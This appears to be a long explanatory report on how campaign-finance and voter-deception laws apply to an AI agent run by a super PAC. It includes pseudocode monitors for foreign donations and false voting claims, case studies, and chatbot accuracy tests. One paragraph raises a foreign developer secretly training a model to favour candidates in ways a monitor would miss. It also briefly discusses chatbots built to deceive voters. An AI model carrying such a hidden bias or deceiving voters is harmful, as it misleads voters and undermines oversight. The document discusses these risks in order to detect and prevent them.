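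Under the regulation's safe harbour, a recipient who sees one of the four facts has made a reasonable inquiry if it asks for and obtains a copy of the donor's current US passport. This protects the recipient from a charge of wilful blindness unless it actually knows that the money is foreign. A green-card holder spending a year abroad has no US passport. The FEC accepts other credible evidence of permanent residence, but a person has to decide what is credible.

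### Three donors

These rules translate into a short check:

```
check_donation(gift, donor, log, records):

  if log or records show that the money is from
     a foreign national:
       return BLOCK, "return it, or refund it if deposited"

  if log contains any unlisted sign of foreign money:
       return REFER, "a person should look into it"

  listed_warning = foreign passport used as identification
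                or foreign address
                or cheque or wire from a foreign bank
                or donor lives abroad

  if not listed_warning:
       return ALLOW

  if records contain donor's current US passport:
       return ALLOW

  return REFER, "hold the money and ask for proof"
```

Suppose the super PAC Lakeshore Votes receives $200 from each of three people.

Ana Petrović lives in Cleveland and pays from an American bank account. The check finds no warning signs, so the monitor allows the donation without information about her green card. She is a Serbian citizen, but the donation is legal because she has that green card.

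Daniel Reed is a US citizen who teaches in Lisbon. His Portuguese address triggers a warning, and the monitor refers the donation. After he sends a copy of his passport and the super PAC files it, the check allows this donation and later ones until the passport expires. Blocking all foreign addresses would be simpler but would turn away citizens who have the right to give.

Liam Fraser lives in Seattle and has an American bank account, so none of the four facts applies. But two weeks earlier, he replied to one of the agent's campaign texts that he was a Canadian on a work visa. That makes him a foreign national, so the monitor must block his donation. To do this, it has to search the agent's text conversations as well as the donation form. It is less clear whether a super PAC legally knows information that only its software has processed, but the monitor should assume that it does.

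If Liam had never mentioned his visa, his money would have passed the check. He would have broken the law, but Lakeshore Votes probably would not have.

According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), a committee must return or deposit a doubtful contribution within 10 days of receiving it and resolve the doubt within 30. Until the doubt is resolved, the committee must not spend a deposited contribution and must keep a written record of why it may be illegal. If the committee later discovers that an apparently legal contribution was foreign, it has 30 days from the discovery. Software can track all of this well. It could also stop the example agent from spending doubtful money on ads, provided the budget given to the agent excludes that money.

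An agent also needs to check before it asks for money, because soliciting a foreign contribution is illegal even if nobody gives. The same guidance describes a US citizen abroad who wanted to raise money from other Americans there. The FEC allowed it, but she had to find out a potential donor's citizenship if she knew facts that would make a reasonable person ask. An agent that sends fundraising emails should therefore check the recipients' addresses before sending, rather than wait for donations to arrive.

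Past cases suggest that a check like this would catch some foreign contributions and miss others. FEC auditors found foreign home addresses in one political committee's donor records, and the committee gave up $13,242.14 in contributions. The code above would have caught those contributions. In another case from the FEC's report, a Mexican company put $100,000 into a candidate's personal account, and the candidate passed it to his committee. A monitor at the committee would have seen only a candidate funding his own campaign.

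A check also has to cover every way of paying. ActBlue, the main platform for small Democratic donations, told Congress in a 2023 letter that it required passport information from donors with addresses abroad. *ActBlue's Lawyers Panicked Over Dem Fundraiser's Illegal Foreign Contributions*, the conservative Western Journal's summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes memos in which ActBlue's former law firm warned that ActBlue had not made donors using PayPal or Venmo verify a passport. ActBlue maintains that its letter was accurate and that many of its few foreign-address donations come from Americans abroad. By October 2026 neither side had proved its case in court, according to The BL:UF's *Republicans Say ActBlue Covered Up Foreign Donations*.

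### American money, foreign decisions

A donation can be illegal even if all the money is American. In 2018 Wheatland Tube, a Pennsylvania pipe maker, gave $1.75 million in three payments to America First Action, a super PAC supporting allies of President Trump. Wheatland's US parent company, Zekelman Industries, had a Canadian chief executive, Barry Zekelman. A lawyer suggested to Zekelman that one of his US companies might contribute. Zekelman discussed the idea with Wheatland's president, Mickey McNamara, a US citizen, who consulted another executive and approved the payments.

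McNamara swore that he had used his independent judgement. The FEC (2021) replied that a foreign national may not take part in the process at all, even if a US citizen has the final say, and Zekelman had brought McNamara the proposal and discussed it with him. The two companies settled for $975,000, the third-largest fine in the agency's history (Ovtchinnikova and Jacobs, 2022, *FEC Imposes Record Fine for Foreign Individual's Role*). The FEC had no evidence of foreign funds. It took no further action against Zekelman or the super PAC (FEC, *MUR #7613 Zekelman Industries, Inc*).

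The donation check above would have allowed all three payments, since they came from an American company with an American address. A monitor at America First Action could hardly have caught them either. A monitor at Wheatland might have caught them if Zekelman had made his proposal by email, but it would have had nothing to read if he had made it in conversation.

The companies settled, so no court tested the FEC's reading. But the commissioners voted 6–0 to find reason to believe that the law had been broken, and they had read the law the same way in an earlier case. In that case, a US company's mostly foreign board created a committee to make donations, gave it $50,000, and appointed the board's one American director as the committee's only member. The commissioners still considered the donations prohibited because foreign nationals had helped to set up and fund the committee.

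It is unclear how little involvement is enough to break the rule. The FEC says a foreign officer may not participate "in any way", which could cover a remark in a corridor. A monitor can't apply that standard to people's conversations, so the practical remedy is to keep foreign executives out of the discussion from the start.

### Who may instruct the agent

Software is neither an individual nor an organisation under the statute, so an AI agent can't be a foreign national. The law applies to the people behind it. Nobody seems to have obtained an FEC ruling on foreign involvement with an AI agent, so most answers have to come from rulings about people.

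| What the foreign national does | Closest authority | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the candidates or the budget, and the agent carries out the choice | The regulation's text | Illegal; settled |
| Gives the agent an election goal and lets it choose the steps | FEC statements on appointing and assigning work to decision-makers | Very probably illegal; inference |
| Translates messages or draws graphics without pay | FEC rulings on interns and volunteers | Legal if they make no decisions; settled |
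| Repairs the agent's software for a normal fee | General rules on buying services | Probably legal; inference |
| Supplies a general-purpose model on ordinary terms | General rules on buying services | Probably legal; inference |

Suppose Tom Ashby, a British strategist on a work visa, tells Lakeshore Votes' agent to raise turnout in three counties for no more than $200,000, and leaves the choice of ads and voters to the agent. Ashby has made some decisions directly, since he chose the counties and the amount. The FEC has rejected the argument that someone else made the decisions even when that person was a human capable of independent judgment, and the argument is weaker when the decision-maker is an agent. In the Zekelman analysis, the FEC added that foreign nationals must not help select the people who decide on contributions, or give those people election-related work. Giving an agent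 a goal and a budget looks very much like assigning it work.

Edits to the agent's written instructions are harder to classify. If Ashby only corrects the grammar or makes the replies friendlier, he resembles a translator. If he adds that the agent should "focus on suburban women and ignore voters over 70", he has decided where the money goes. Both edits go into the same text file, so a rule about who may open the file would either block the first kind or allow the second. Lakeshore Votes could split the file in two, with goals, budgets and audiences in one part and style in the other.

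A monitor can enforce the division through account permissions. Only staff who have confirmed that they are citizens, US nationals or permanent residents may change the first part or approve spending, and the log records who made each change. If the agent finds an email in which a foreign owner proposes a contribution, it should refer the email to a lawyer before acting on it. These controls would not stop an American employee from entering something Ashby suggested in conversation.

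A model's supplier arguably should be treated differently, because a company that trained a general-purpose model a year ago took no part in any decision by Lakeshore Votes. If the super PAC pays the usual price, it has received no gift. A model that anyone can download for free is probably fine too, although the FEC would have to confirm this. But free access offered to only one super PAC, or free custom work, would look like a contribution from a foreign company. If the supplier's foreign staff chose which voters to target, they would also be taking part in the super PAC's decisions.

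A foreign developer might also secretly train a model to favour certain candidates. That could be indirect participation, which the regulation forbids, but the super PAC's monitor would see only a series of plausible choices. Comparing the model's plans with those of another supplier's model might reveal a consistent bias, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Issue speech and unpaid help

The leading case on whether foreigners may spend their own money on US elections is *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*. Benjamin Bluman and Asenath Steiman, who were living and working legally in the United States on temporary visas, wanted to support candidates. A three-judge court ruled against them in an opinion by Kavanaugh (2011). According to the FEC's summary, the court reasoned that government may exclude foreign citizens from activities that are part of democratic self-government, such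 as voting and serving on juries, and that paying to influence an election is another such activity. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in January 2012 without hearing argument.

The court also limited the ban. Foreign nationals may not give to candidates and parties or pay for express advocacy, but they may still spend money to speak about political issues. A Canadian company could therefore pay for texts telling voters in Ohio that tariffs raise the price of food, but not for texts telling them to vote against a senator.

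Lawyers disagree about ads that fall between these two. The statute also bans foreign spending on electioneering communications. The Institute for Free Speech's *Part II* reads *Bluman* as leaving that ban in place. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* quotes the opinion's statement that the law doesn't apply to speech without express advocacy. It argues that this lets foreign governments spend millions as long as they avoid phrases like "Vote for Clinton".

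The statute's wording supports the first reading for television ads. Online, the Campaign Legal Center's worry seems justified, because electioneering communications don't include internet ads. An agent working for a foreign client could write thousands of posts attacking a senator's record on tariffs, pay to promote them in October, and never ask for a vote. Some of those posts might still count as express advocacy under the FEC's reasonable-person test, but many wouldn't.

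An advertising firm that wants a clear rule could base it on a 1984 FEC opinion, which let a foreign national pay for ads about bias in the news media. The ads mentioned no candidates, political offices, parties, serving federal officeholders or elections. Software can use public records to check ads for most of these. A ban on mentioning any of them in foreign-funded ads is stricter than *Bluman* requires, so the firm would turn away some lawful ads.

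Foreign nationals may also volunteer. The FEC found no violation when Elton John performed unpaid at a fundraising concert and let the campaign use his name in emails promoting it. It has allowed one foreign national to speak at campaign events and ask for contributions, and another to design graphics and a website for a political committee. In each case the volunteer had to stay out of the committee's decisions. Nobody may pay for the work, either. When third parties gave a foreign intern a $3,000 stipend, the FEC counted the money as a contribution from them to the party committee she was helping.

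These rulings assume that a volunteer gives time. A foreign volunteer who brings an AI agent may also contribute several thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the exemption covers "personal services". This suggests that spending an hour writing prompts is volunteering, but paying a large bill to run the agent looks more like a gift of something valuable. A careful committee would run the agent on its own account and pay for it.

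### Ballot measures and state law

Voters in many states decide some laws directly, and the FEC doesn't think the federal ban on foreign money applies to those votes. In 2021 it considered foreign companies' donations to state ballot campaigns, including a campaign against I-186, a Montana mining measure. Cooksey's *interpretive statement re soft money and ballot initiatives* explains the FEC's conclusion that a vote on a measure is not a "Federal, State, or local election". The commission approved the analysis by five votes to one, according to its *MUR #7523 Stop I-186 to Protect Miners and Jobs*.

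There is a reasonable argument that the ban covers ballot measures. The FEC's *Statement of Reasons* recounts that the ban applied only to elections "to any political office" until 2002, when Congress removed those words. For now the FEC's contrary view stands, with an exception from 1989 for a ballot committee that had coordinated with a candidate's campaign.

States have been banning foreign spending on ballot measures, which the federal ban does not cover. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns* lists 19 states with bans, nine of them enacted in 2025. An opinion column in The Blaze, *Foreign money is pouring into ballot battles. Half the states aren't ready* (2026), counted 25 in October, including partial bans. In July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the federal ban to ballot measures. Mondaq's *Compliance Notes* records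 that the bill went to a Senate committee, where it remained in mid-October.

The state laws don't all use the federal definition. Ohio's 2024 law treats permanent residents as foreign nationals, and it covers candidates for state office as well as ballot measures. The three donors from Cleveland, Lisbon and Seattle therefore get different answers depending on where their money goes:

| Donor | US Senate candidate | Candidate for Ohio governor | Ohio ballot measure | Measure in a state with no ban |
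|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, green card | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Daniel, US citizen abroad | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Liam, work visa | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Ana's donation passed the federal check because nothing about it looked foreign. An agent raising money for an Ohio race would need to ask whether she is a citizen, which the federal rules give it no reason to do. The monitor also has to know what the money is for, because her address and bank details are the same in every column.

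A trial court blocked Ohio's law, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order by two votes to one in *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership et al. v. Yost et al* (2025). The majority thought Ohio would probably win on the free-speech claims, but its two judges admitted in a separate opinion that Supreme Court precedent left them unsure whether the question had "a clearly right or wrong legal answer". They left the challengers' vagueness claim to the trial court, which never ruled on it. Both sides agreed to drop the case that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to Ohio's Ban on Foreign Campaign Donations Is Dropped* (2025).

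Other states look at where a donor's own money came from. In Kansas, donors to a campaign about a constitutional amendment must certify that they haven't received more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the past four years. Violators can be banned from such advocacy for up to four years, according to HPPR's *Federal judge denies Kansas officials' attempt to toss challenge to ballot advocacy* (2026). Steptoe reads the Kansas limit as covering only political contributions and spending. It reads the Kentucky and Tennessee laws, which use the same figure, as counting money of any kind, so a farm that sold $100,000 of soybeans to a Japanese buyer might have to stay out of a ballot campaign. An agent can confirm that a donor signed the certificate, but it can't audit four years of the donor's accounts.

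Some laws bar election spending by companies whose foreign ownership reaches a set level. Maine's voters approved one in 2023 that applies when a foreign government holds 5 percent or more of a company. A monitor with reliable ownership data could easily check this. But a federal appeals court held in 2025 that the law was probably unconstitutional, because it would silence companies that Americans ran and mostly owned. In autumn 2026 a trial judge permanently blocked important parts of it (Erikson, 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court*). A legal challenge also defeated a similar Minnesota law with a 1 percent limit, but no one has challenged Alaska's 5 percent limit. A monitor that loaded every state's published threshold would therefore enforce some rules that no longer apply.

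### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect in October 2025, firms that sell political advertising services must, in the three months before an election or referendum, serve only sponsors who declare that they are eligible. An eligible sponsor is an EU citizen, a non-EU national who lives permanently in the EU and can vote in that election, or an organisation established in the EU that no non-EU person or organisation ultimately owns or controls.

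The EU rule covers referendums, so the EU has no equivalent of the American gap for ballot measures. The rule is also stricter about ownership. A Milan company with a Swiss parent couldn't buy a political ad in those three months, whereas the Delaware company with a Japanese parent may buy one in the United States if its money and decision-makers are American.

The EU rule is relatively easy for an ad seller's agent to apply because it depends on a date and a declaration. The seller has to ask for the declaration and request a correction if it is obviously wrong. The agent therefore has much less to investigate than an American committee does after a warning sign, but a sponsor who lies plausibly will pass the check.

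The United Kingdom has separate rules on foreign donations and campaign spending, but its foreign interference offence, in the National Security Act 2023, doesn't depend on nationality or money. Prosecutors must show that a person acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one, and used a prohibited method such as coercion or misrepresentation. They must also show that the person intended, or was reckless about causing, a particular effect, such as interfering with how people take part in political processes. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

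"Foreign power" means a foreign state, its agencies or its governing party. A Canadian retiree who uses her own money to pay for truthful posts about a British referendum therefore does not commit the offence, though other spending rules may apply to her. A British citizen who runs a network of fake local personas for a foreign ministry could be guilty of it. Misrepresentation includes lying about who is speaking, and can include presenting true facts misleadingly.

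A monitor could catch false identities by comparing who an agent claims to be in its messages with the records of who operates it. If the agent tells voters in Leeds that it is a local nurse, the monitor can block the message without knowing who ordered it. The link to a foreign government is much harder to find, because a client who uses a false identity is unlikely to mention that government in the agent's instructions.

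## False information about when, where and how to vote

False voting information is the easiest kind of false speech for a monitor to catch. An election office sets and publishes the polling hours, so anyone can look them up, whereas software that processes a donation can't determine the donor's citizenship. A polling place's address also leaves much less room for dispute than the description of a congressman's vote, which the two sides in *Driehaus* could argue over.

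Correct voting information depends on the place and the day. On November 3, 2026, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received texts saying that their polling places had changed. The county said it hadn't sent them, according to Townhall's *Here We Go Again* (2026). UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), summarizing CNN's reporting, notes that Florida had moved nearly two dozen polling places because of flooding. A monitor has to look up the address each time, because one that treated every "your polling place has moved" text as a hoax would have blocked accurate and urgent messages in Florida.

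Some misleading election texts aren't about when, where or how to vote. In October 2026, Arizona voters received a self-described "official 2026 Independent voter guide" that listed only Republicans, according to KJZZ's *Who is sending misleading text messages to Arizona voters?* (2026). The guide may have misled people about who was behind it, but KJZZ reports no false statement in it about the voting process, so an official record of dates and polling places wouldn't help a monitor judge it.

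### What the statutes cover

Minnesota has had a ban since 2023 of the kind that a Supreme Court footnote in *Mansky* appeared to allow. Maryland passed a different kind of ban in May 2026. Nine Democratic senators introduced a federal bill, S. 2912, in September 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

The table compares the main provisions of the Minnesota Legislature's *Intimidation and Interference with the Voting Process; Penalties*, the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), and the U.S. Congress's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025).

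| Provision | What it covers | Period | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota 211B.075 | Materially false information, sent by any means | Within 60 days of an election | Knows it is materially false and intends to impede or prevent voting |
| Maryland chapter 444, civil claim | Incorrect or misleading information about the time, place or manner of an election, its results, or voting rights | Any time | Spreads it knowingly and deliberately, or with reckless disregard |
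| Maryland chapter 444, crime | A deepfake used to produce materially false information | Any time | Acts knowingly or recklessly, with a listed aim such as misrepresenting voting methods |
| S. 2912, general ban | Materially false information about the time, place or manner of a federal election, or who may vote | 60 days before the election | Knows it is materially false and intends to impede or prevent voting |
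| S. 2912, AI clause | Use of an AI system to produce information on the same subjects | 60 days before the election | Intends to produce false information and to impede or prevent voting |

A monitor can check whether a message was sent during the period a law covers, and usually whether its claims are true, but the mental element is difficult to check. Because a super PAC has no legitimate reason to send voters false voting information, it can avoid most of that difficulty by giving its agent a stricter rule than any of these laws, one that prohibits sending such information even by accident.

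Minnesota's ban covers anyone who causes information to be transmitted, so a person who uses software to send a lie is not obviously exempt. Violating the ban is a crime, and the attorney general, a county attorney or an injured person can also sue. A court may add a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. If the court counted every text separately, an agent that sent 20,000 texts could expose its principal to up to $20 million in penalties.

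Maryland's civil provision is broader because it covers misleading as well as false information. But the State Board of Elections can sue only if it has spent money correcting the message, and to recover damages it must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The criminal provision, which carries up to five years in prison, covers only deepfakes that caused or were intended to cause harm to a voter, potential voter or petition. Its sponsor's examples, in *Slate of Maryland election reform bills set to go into law* (2026), are fake images of a polling place on fire and of immigration officers at a voting site.

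The AI clause in S. 2912 addresses a problem that the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) raised. Somebody who builds a chatbot to deceive voters may never read its messages, so they may not know that any particular one is false. The Brennan Center proposed that knowing the tool was designed to produce false claims should be enough. The bill instead requires an intent to produce false information. That covers a person who tells an agent to invent polling places, but it may not cover one who tells it to "keep the other side's voters at home" and doesn't care how, if the agent then produces false information.

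The bill's criminal section is narrower than its civil one. It omits the AI clause, and it covers lies about the "time or place" of an election but not the manner. A false claim that people can vote by text message is most naturally a lie about manner. Prosecutors could argue that "vote from home" also gives a false place. It is odd that the bill leaves this in doubt, since its findings cite a text-to-vote case as a reason to pass it.

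### The text-to-vote case

No federal statute specifically bans lying to people about how to vote. Section 594 of the federal criminal code punishes intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, and 52 U.S.C. 10101 forbids similar conduct. Prosecutors have used section 241 of the criminal code against deception. Congress passed it in 1870 as part of its response to southern resistance to Reconstruction, and it punishes two or more people who conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone in the exercise of a federal right.

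They used it against Douglass Mackey, whose case the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounts in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). Mackey posted on Twitter under the name of a film character, Ricky Vaughn, and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. On November 1, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Just after midnight he posted a similar one in Spanish, and on the same day he reposted a third from another user.

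About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to that number, which other people besides Mackey were also circulating. The Clinton campaign had already noticed the images and contacted its texting company. About 98 percent of those who texted received an automatic reply saying that the ad didn't come from the campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had kept anyone from voting.

At Mackey's trial in March 2023, the jurors told the judge they couldn't agree. The judge asked them to keep trying, and they convicted Mackey. He received a seven-month sentence.

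On appeal, both sides accepted that Mackey would not have broken section 241 by posting the images on his own. The prosecution had to prove that he had joined an agreement, and it argued that he had read about the scheme in a private Twitter group called the War Room. Members had shared similar images and discussed how to make them convincing. But the group received over 600 messages a day, and only 12 of those in evidence concerned the scheme. Mackey hadn't posted in the group for two weeks, and testified that he never saw the 12 messages. He had downloaded his first two images from 4chan, a public message board.

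Mackey also didn't follow the group's suggestion to say in the images that only Clinton's voters could vote this way. Members had worried that Trump supporters might believe the images and stay home. In July 2025, the three judges unanimously reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal, because no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that he had joined a conspiracy.

That question might have been easier to answer about an AI agent, because the action log would show whether the 12 messages were among the agent's inputs before it posted, though not what its principal had read elsewhere.

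The court assumed, without deciding, that section 241 covers lies about voting. It also didn't decide whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right district. *Threading the Needle in United States v. Mackey* (Raju and Chen, 2024) sets out the dispute over the word "injure" in the section. Prosecutors argued that it includes using deception to stop someone's vote from counting. Mackey argued that the section covers only coercion and ballot-box stuffing, and that the prosecutors' reading would also make it a crime to lie about which candidate deserves a vote.

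Raju and Chen, whose organisations worked on a brief in the case, propose a middle course. They read "injure" in section 241 as causing the kind of harm people can sue over. Courts have long let people sue someone who intentionally denies them a vote, so the section would cover a lie about how to vote but not one about a candidate's record. They point out that the Supreme Court has already read "injured" this way in a closely related 1871 law. Their reading would give a monitor a fairly clear boundary, but the appeals court didn't rule on it.

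The reversal also shows how poorly section 241 fits software. The section requires "two or more persons" to conspire, so it apparently doesn't cover someone who works alone and tells an agent to send a million false texts.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Biden's. According to iNFOnews' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), the voice used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election". Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the calls. The Brennan Center says the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

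The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and calls, acted first. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the next month, after finding that the calls displayed a false caller ID. A federal civil suit against him was proceeding in March 2025, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025).

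In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had been charged with voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, and impersonating a candidate. Kramer had told an interviewer that he didn't think the calls had reduced turnout, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024).

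Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the wording of the call made the case harder to prosecute than a false date would have. Prosecutors alleged that the call suggested people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November. That claim would be false, but it isn't explicit in the line about saving a vote. Software that extracted only explicit claims from the script would find no wrong date, place or rule.

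The caller ID is easier to test, because a monitor can compare the number voters will see with a list of numbers the principal controls. It can also check whether a call uses a synthetic voice. In 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI voices count as "artificial" under federal robocall law, which generally requires consent for such calls to mobile phones. As the Brennan Center points out, the law still allows political robocalls to landlines without consent, so the monitor would also need to check whether each call goes to a mobile phone or a landline.

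### Checking a claim before sending it

A check for voting information has to find the claims in a message, work out where they apply and compare them with a current official record. It could run like this each time the agent is about to send a text:

```
check_voting_claims(message, recipient, send_time, records):

  if message mentions police, immigration officers,
     arrest, penalties or danger in connection with voting:
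       return REFER, "possible threat"

  claims = every express or implied statement about
           when, where or how to vote, or who may vote

  for each claim in claims:

       answer = official record for this recipient's
                precinct and election, valid at send_time

       if answer is missing, out of date, or in conflict
          with another official source:
            return REFER, "ask the election office"

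       if claim conflicts with answer:
            return BLOCK, "correct it from the record"

       if claim omits an important exception in answer:
            return BLOCK, "add the exception"

  return ALLOW
```

A language model has to extract the claim, because ordinary code can't recognise all the ways of saying that the polls are open. Matching the claim to a place is easier for the example agent than for a public chatbot, because the super PAC's voter file has an address for each recipient, although some of them will have moved. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88 percent of its answers about the nearest polling place, since it had no way to know the voter's address.

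States United recommends checking state election websites because the office that publishes a deadline usually also administers it, so changes appear there first. How recent the information must be depends on the claim. A week-old copy of the general election date is fine, but on election day an agent may need to check a polling place again before sending each batch of texts.

The comparison is simple for a date or an address, but it requires a model or a person for rules with exceptions. The monitor should store each exception with its rule, so that "bring identification" always appears with an explanation of what happens to a voter who has none.

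### Why the monitor shouldn't rely on a model's memory

In early 2024, language models were too inaccurate to replace the official record for checking claims about voting, although asking a model would be easier. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports a test of five models by a group that included more than 40 state and local election officials. The testers rated 51 percent of 130 answers inaccurate, according to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections*. An answer from Meta's Llama 2 falsely stated that Californians could vote by text message.

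Models have improved since then, but researchers disagree about how much. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the most detailed of the recent tests. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026) describes another, by the company Forum AI. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers an ongoing study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

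| Test | Date | Design | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI about registration and election dates in six states | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google AI 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 402 answers from the same products to a wider set of questions, mostly about three states | 0% for both |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 900 English answers about voting from six models in ten states | 12% outdated or wrong, and 16% incomplete |
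| Forum AI, in AFP | Autumn 2026 | Election questions to eight models, including questions about candidates | Almost 40% had at least one factual error |
| IFPG, in NPR | October 2026 | Voters' questions to seven chatbots | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics outdated or wrong |

The zero in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because partway through the round Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statement that could be wrong. ChatGPT's score is more impressive because it continued to answer in prose. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where a monitor would most need to be right, so they probably found more errors than they would have nationwide.

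Results varied widely between models in de la Fuente and colleagues' test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89 percent of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 percent of the time. All six models did worse in Spanish, where the average fell from 71 to 55 percent, mostly because the answers left things out. A super PAC that texts voters in several languages should therefore check the message in each language.

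The IFPG study found wrong or outdated information in about a third of the answers about voting from Anthropic's Claude, a quarter of those from Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth of those from ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results. Tests through the programming interface are more relevant to a monitor, because a super PAC's software would normally connect to the model that way.

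Some of the mistakes could keep people from voting. When Forum AI asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania, the model gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail ballot, a week after the real deadline. IFPG judged that 5.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

Models give better answers when they look things up. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete. According to Anchor Change, OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use the nonprofit Democracy Works' data on registration, voting locations and deadlines, starting in autumn 2026. A monitor could use a similar feed.

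A model can misread a source it has been given. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages about German parties' positions and scored how faithfully, neutrally and cautiously the models reported them. The average score was 97 percent when the passage was clear and 80 percent when two passages contradicted each other. The test didn't cover voting rules, but the result supports referring a message to a person when official sources conflict, rather than letting the model choose between them.

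### Three messages

In 2024, a complaint accused a Michigan state representative's campaign of texting voters on the afternoon of Election Day that "Polls will open tomorrow at 7:00am." FOX 17's *‘Polls will open tomorrow’* reported the accusation before the campaign had responded. The text would have been correct a day earlier. Suppose the example agent writes the same sentence on Monday, November 2, 2026, and a backlog delays it until Tuesday, Election Day.

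A check on Monday would allow the message, but a check at the moment of sending would block it, because "tomorrow" would then mean November 4 and the official record gives November 3. The super PAC can also require its agent to write out dates, so that a late text is at worst useless. Voters who believed the delayed text would miss the election, but sending it would probably not be an offence under Minnesota's law, because nobody knew it was false or meant to stop anyone from voting.

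An agent drafts this text for voters in Utah: "State law requires a four-digit ID number on your mail ballot." The sentence is true but misleading. De la Fuente and colleagues explain that in 2026, election officials could still count a ballot without the number by verifying the voter's signature. A voter who can't find the number might wrongly conclude that returning the ballot is pointless.

Comparing the sentence with the rule alone would reveal no conflict. The check blocks the draft only if the record includes the signature option and the model treats it as relevant. De la Fuente and colleagues' results suggest that direct questions help. When they asked models specifically about the number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature option. When they asked broader questions about mail voting, nine answers mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature option. For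 every requirement in a message, the monitor should therefore check what happens to a voter who can't meet it.

The agent can then add, "If you can't provide it, officials can check your signature instead." Without that addition, the message is still true, so it probably isn't the materially false information that Minnesota's ban and S. 2912 cover, though a prosecutor could argue that it implies something false. Maryland's civil provision also covers misleading information, so the same kind of omission there could lead to a lawsuit if the sender was at least reckless.

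A staff member asks the agent to post a joke: "Republicans vote on Tuesday, Democrats vote on Wednesday." The check blocks the post because it contains a false date. Most readers would recognise the joke, and a person who posted it to amuse friends would not have the intent that Minnesota's law requires. Maryland's exemption for satire and parody was written for deepfakes, so it is unclear whether it would protect a joke in plain text.

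Mackey also testified that anyone who saw his images would know they couldn't vote from home, and that he had wanted to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign. The appeals court noted that other users might have shared such images purely as satire, or because they believed them. An agent can't predict which readers will take a joke literally, and a super PAC loses little if its agent jokes about something else.

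### Where the check breaks down

Courts can change voting rules faster than people update their websites. In 2025, a court ruled that Pennsylvania officials may not reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is wrong or missing. A year later, all six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested still gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both. In Arizona, a temporary law gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve a problem with their signature, but five of the six models gave the older limit of five business days. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find, which would also make it harder for a monitor to look up the current rules.

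Each record therefore needs a start and end date, and somebody has to track court orders that change the voting rules. If a judge keeps a county's polls open for two extra hours on election night, a monitor using that afternoon's record will block messages that give the correct closing time and allow a text that falsely tells voters they are too late.

Statewide answers also have local exceptions. Most polling places in Michigan close at 8 p.m., but some in the Upper Peninsula, part of which is in another time zone, close at 9 p.m. Detroit time. An agent that sent the whole state one reminder in Detroit time could lead some voters there to give up an hour early. In Ohio, seven of 12 answers about a voter who had moved and missed the deadline to change their address were wrong or outdated, often because they named the wrong polling place. A monitor that relies on the address in its voter file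 could make the same mistake.

Threats are harder to check because they often concern what police or immigration officers might do, and no election office publishes that. The findings in S. 2912 describe 2008 fliers, distributed in mostly Black neighbourhoods, warning that people with unpaid parking tickets could be arrested at the polls. A monitor could block that claim if it had a reliable statement from the police. It would have more difficulty with "Expect officers at your polling place on Tuesday", which may be true and could reassure some readers while frightening others.

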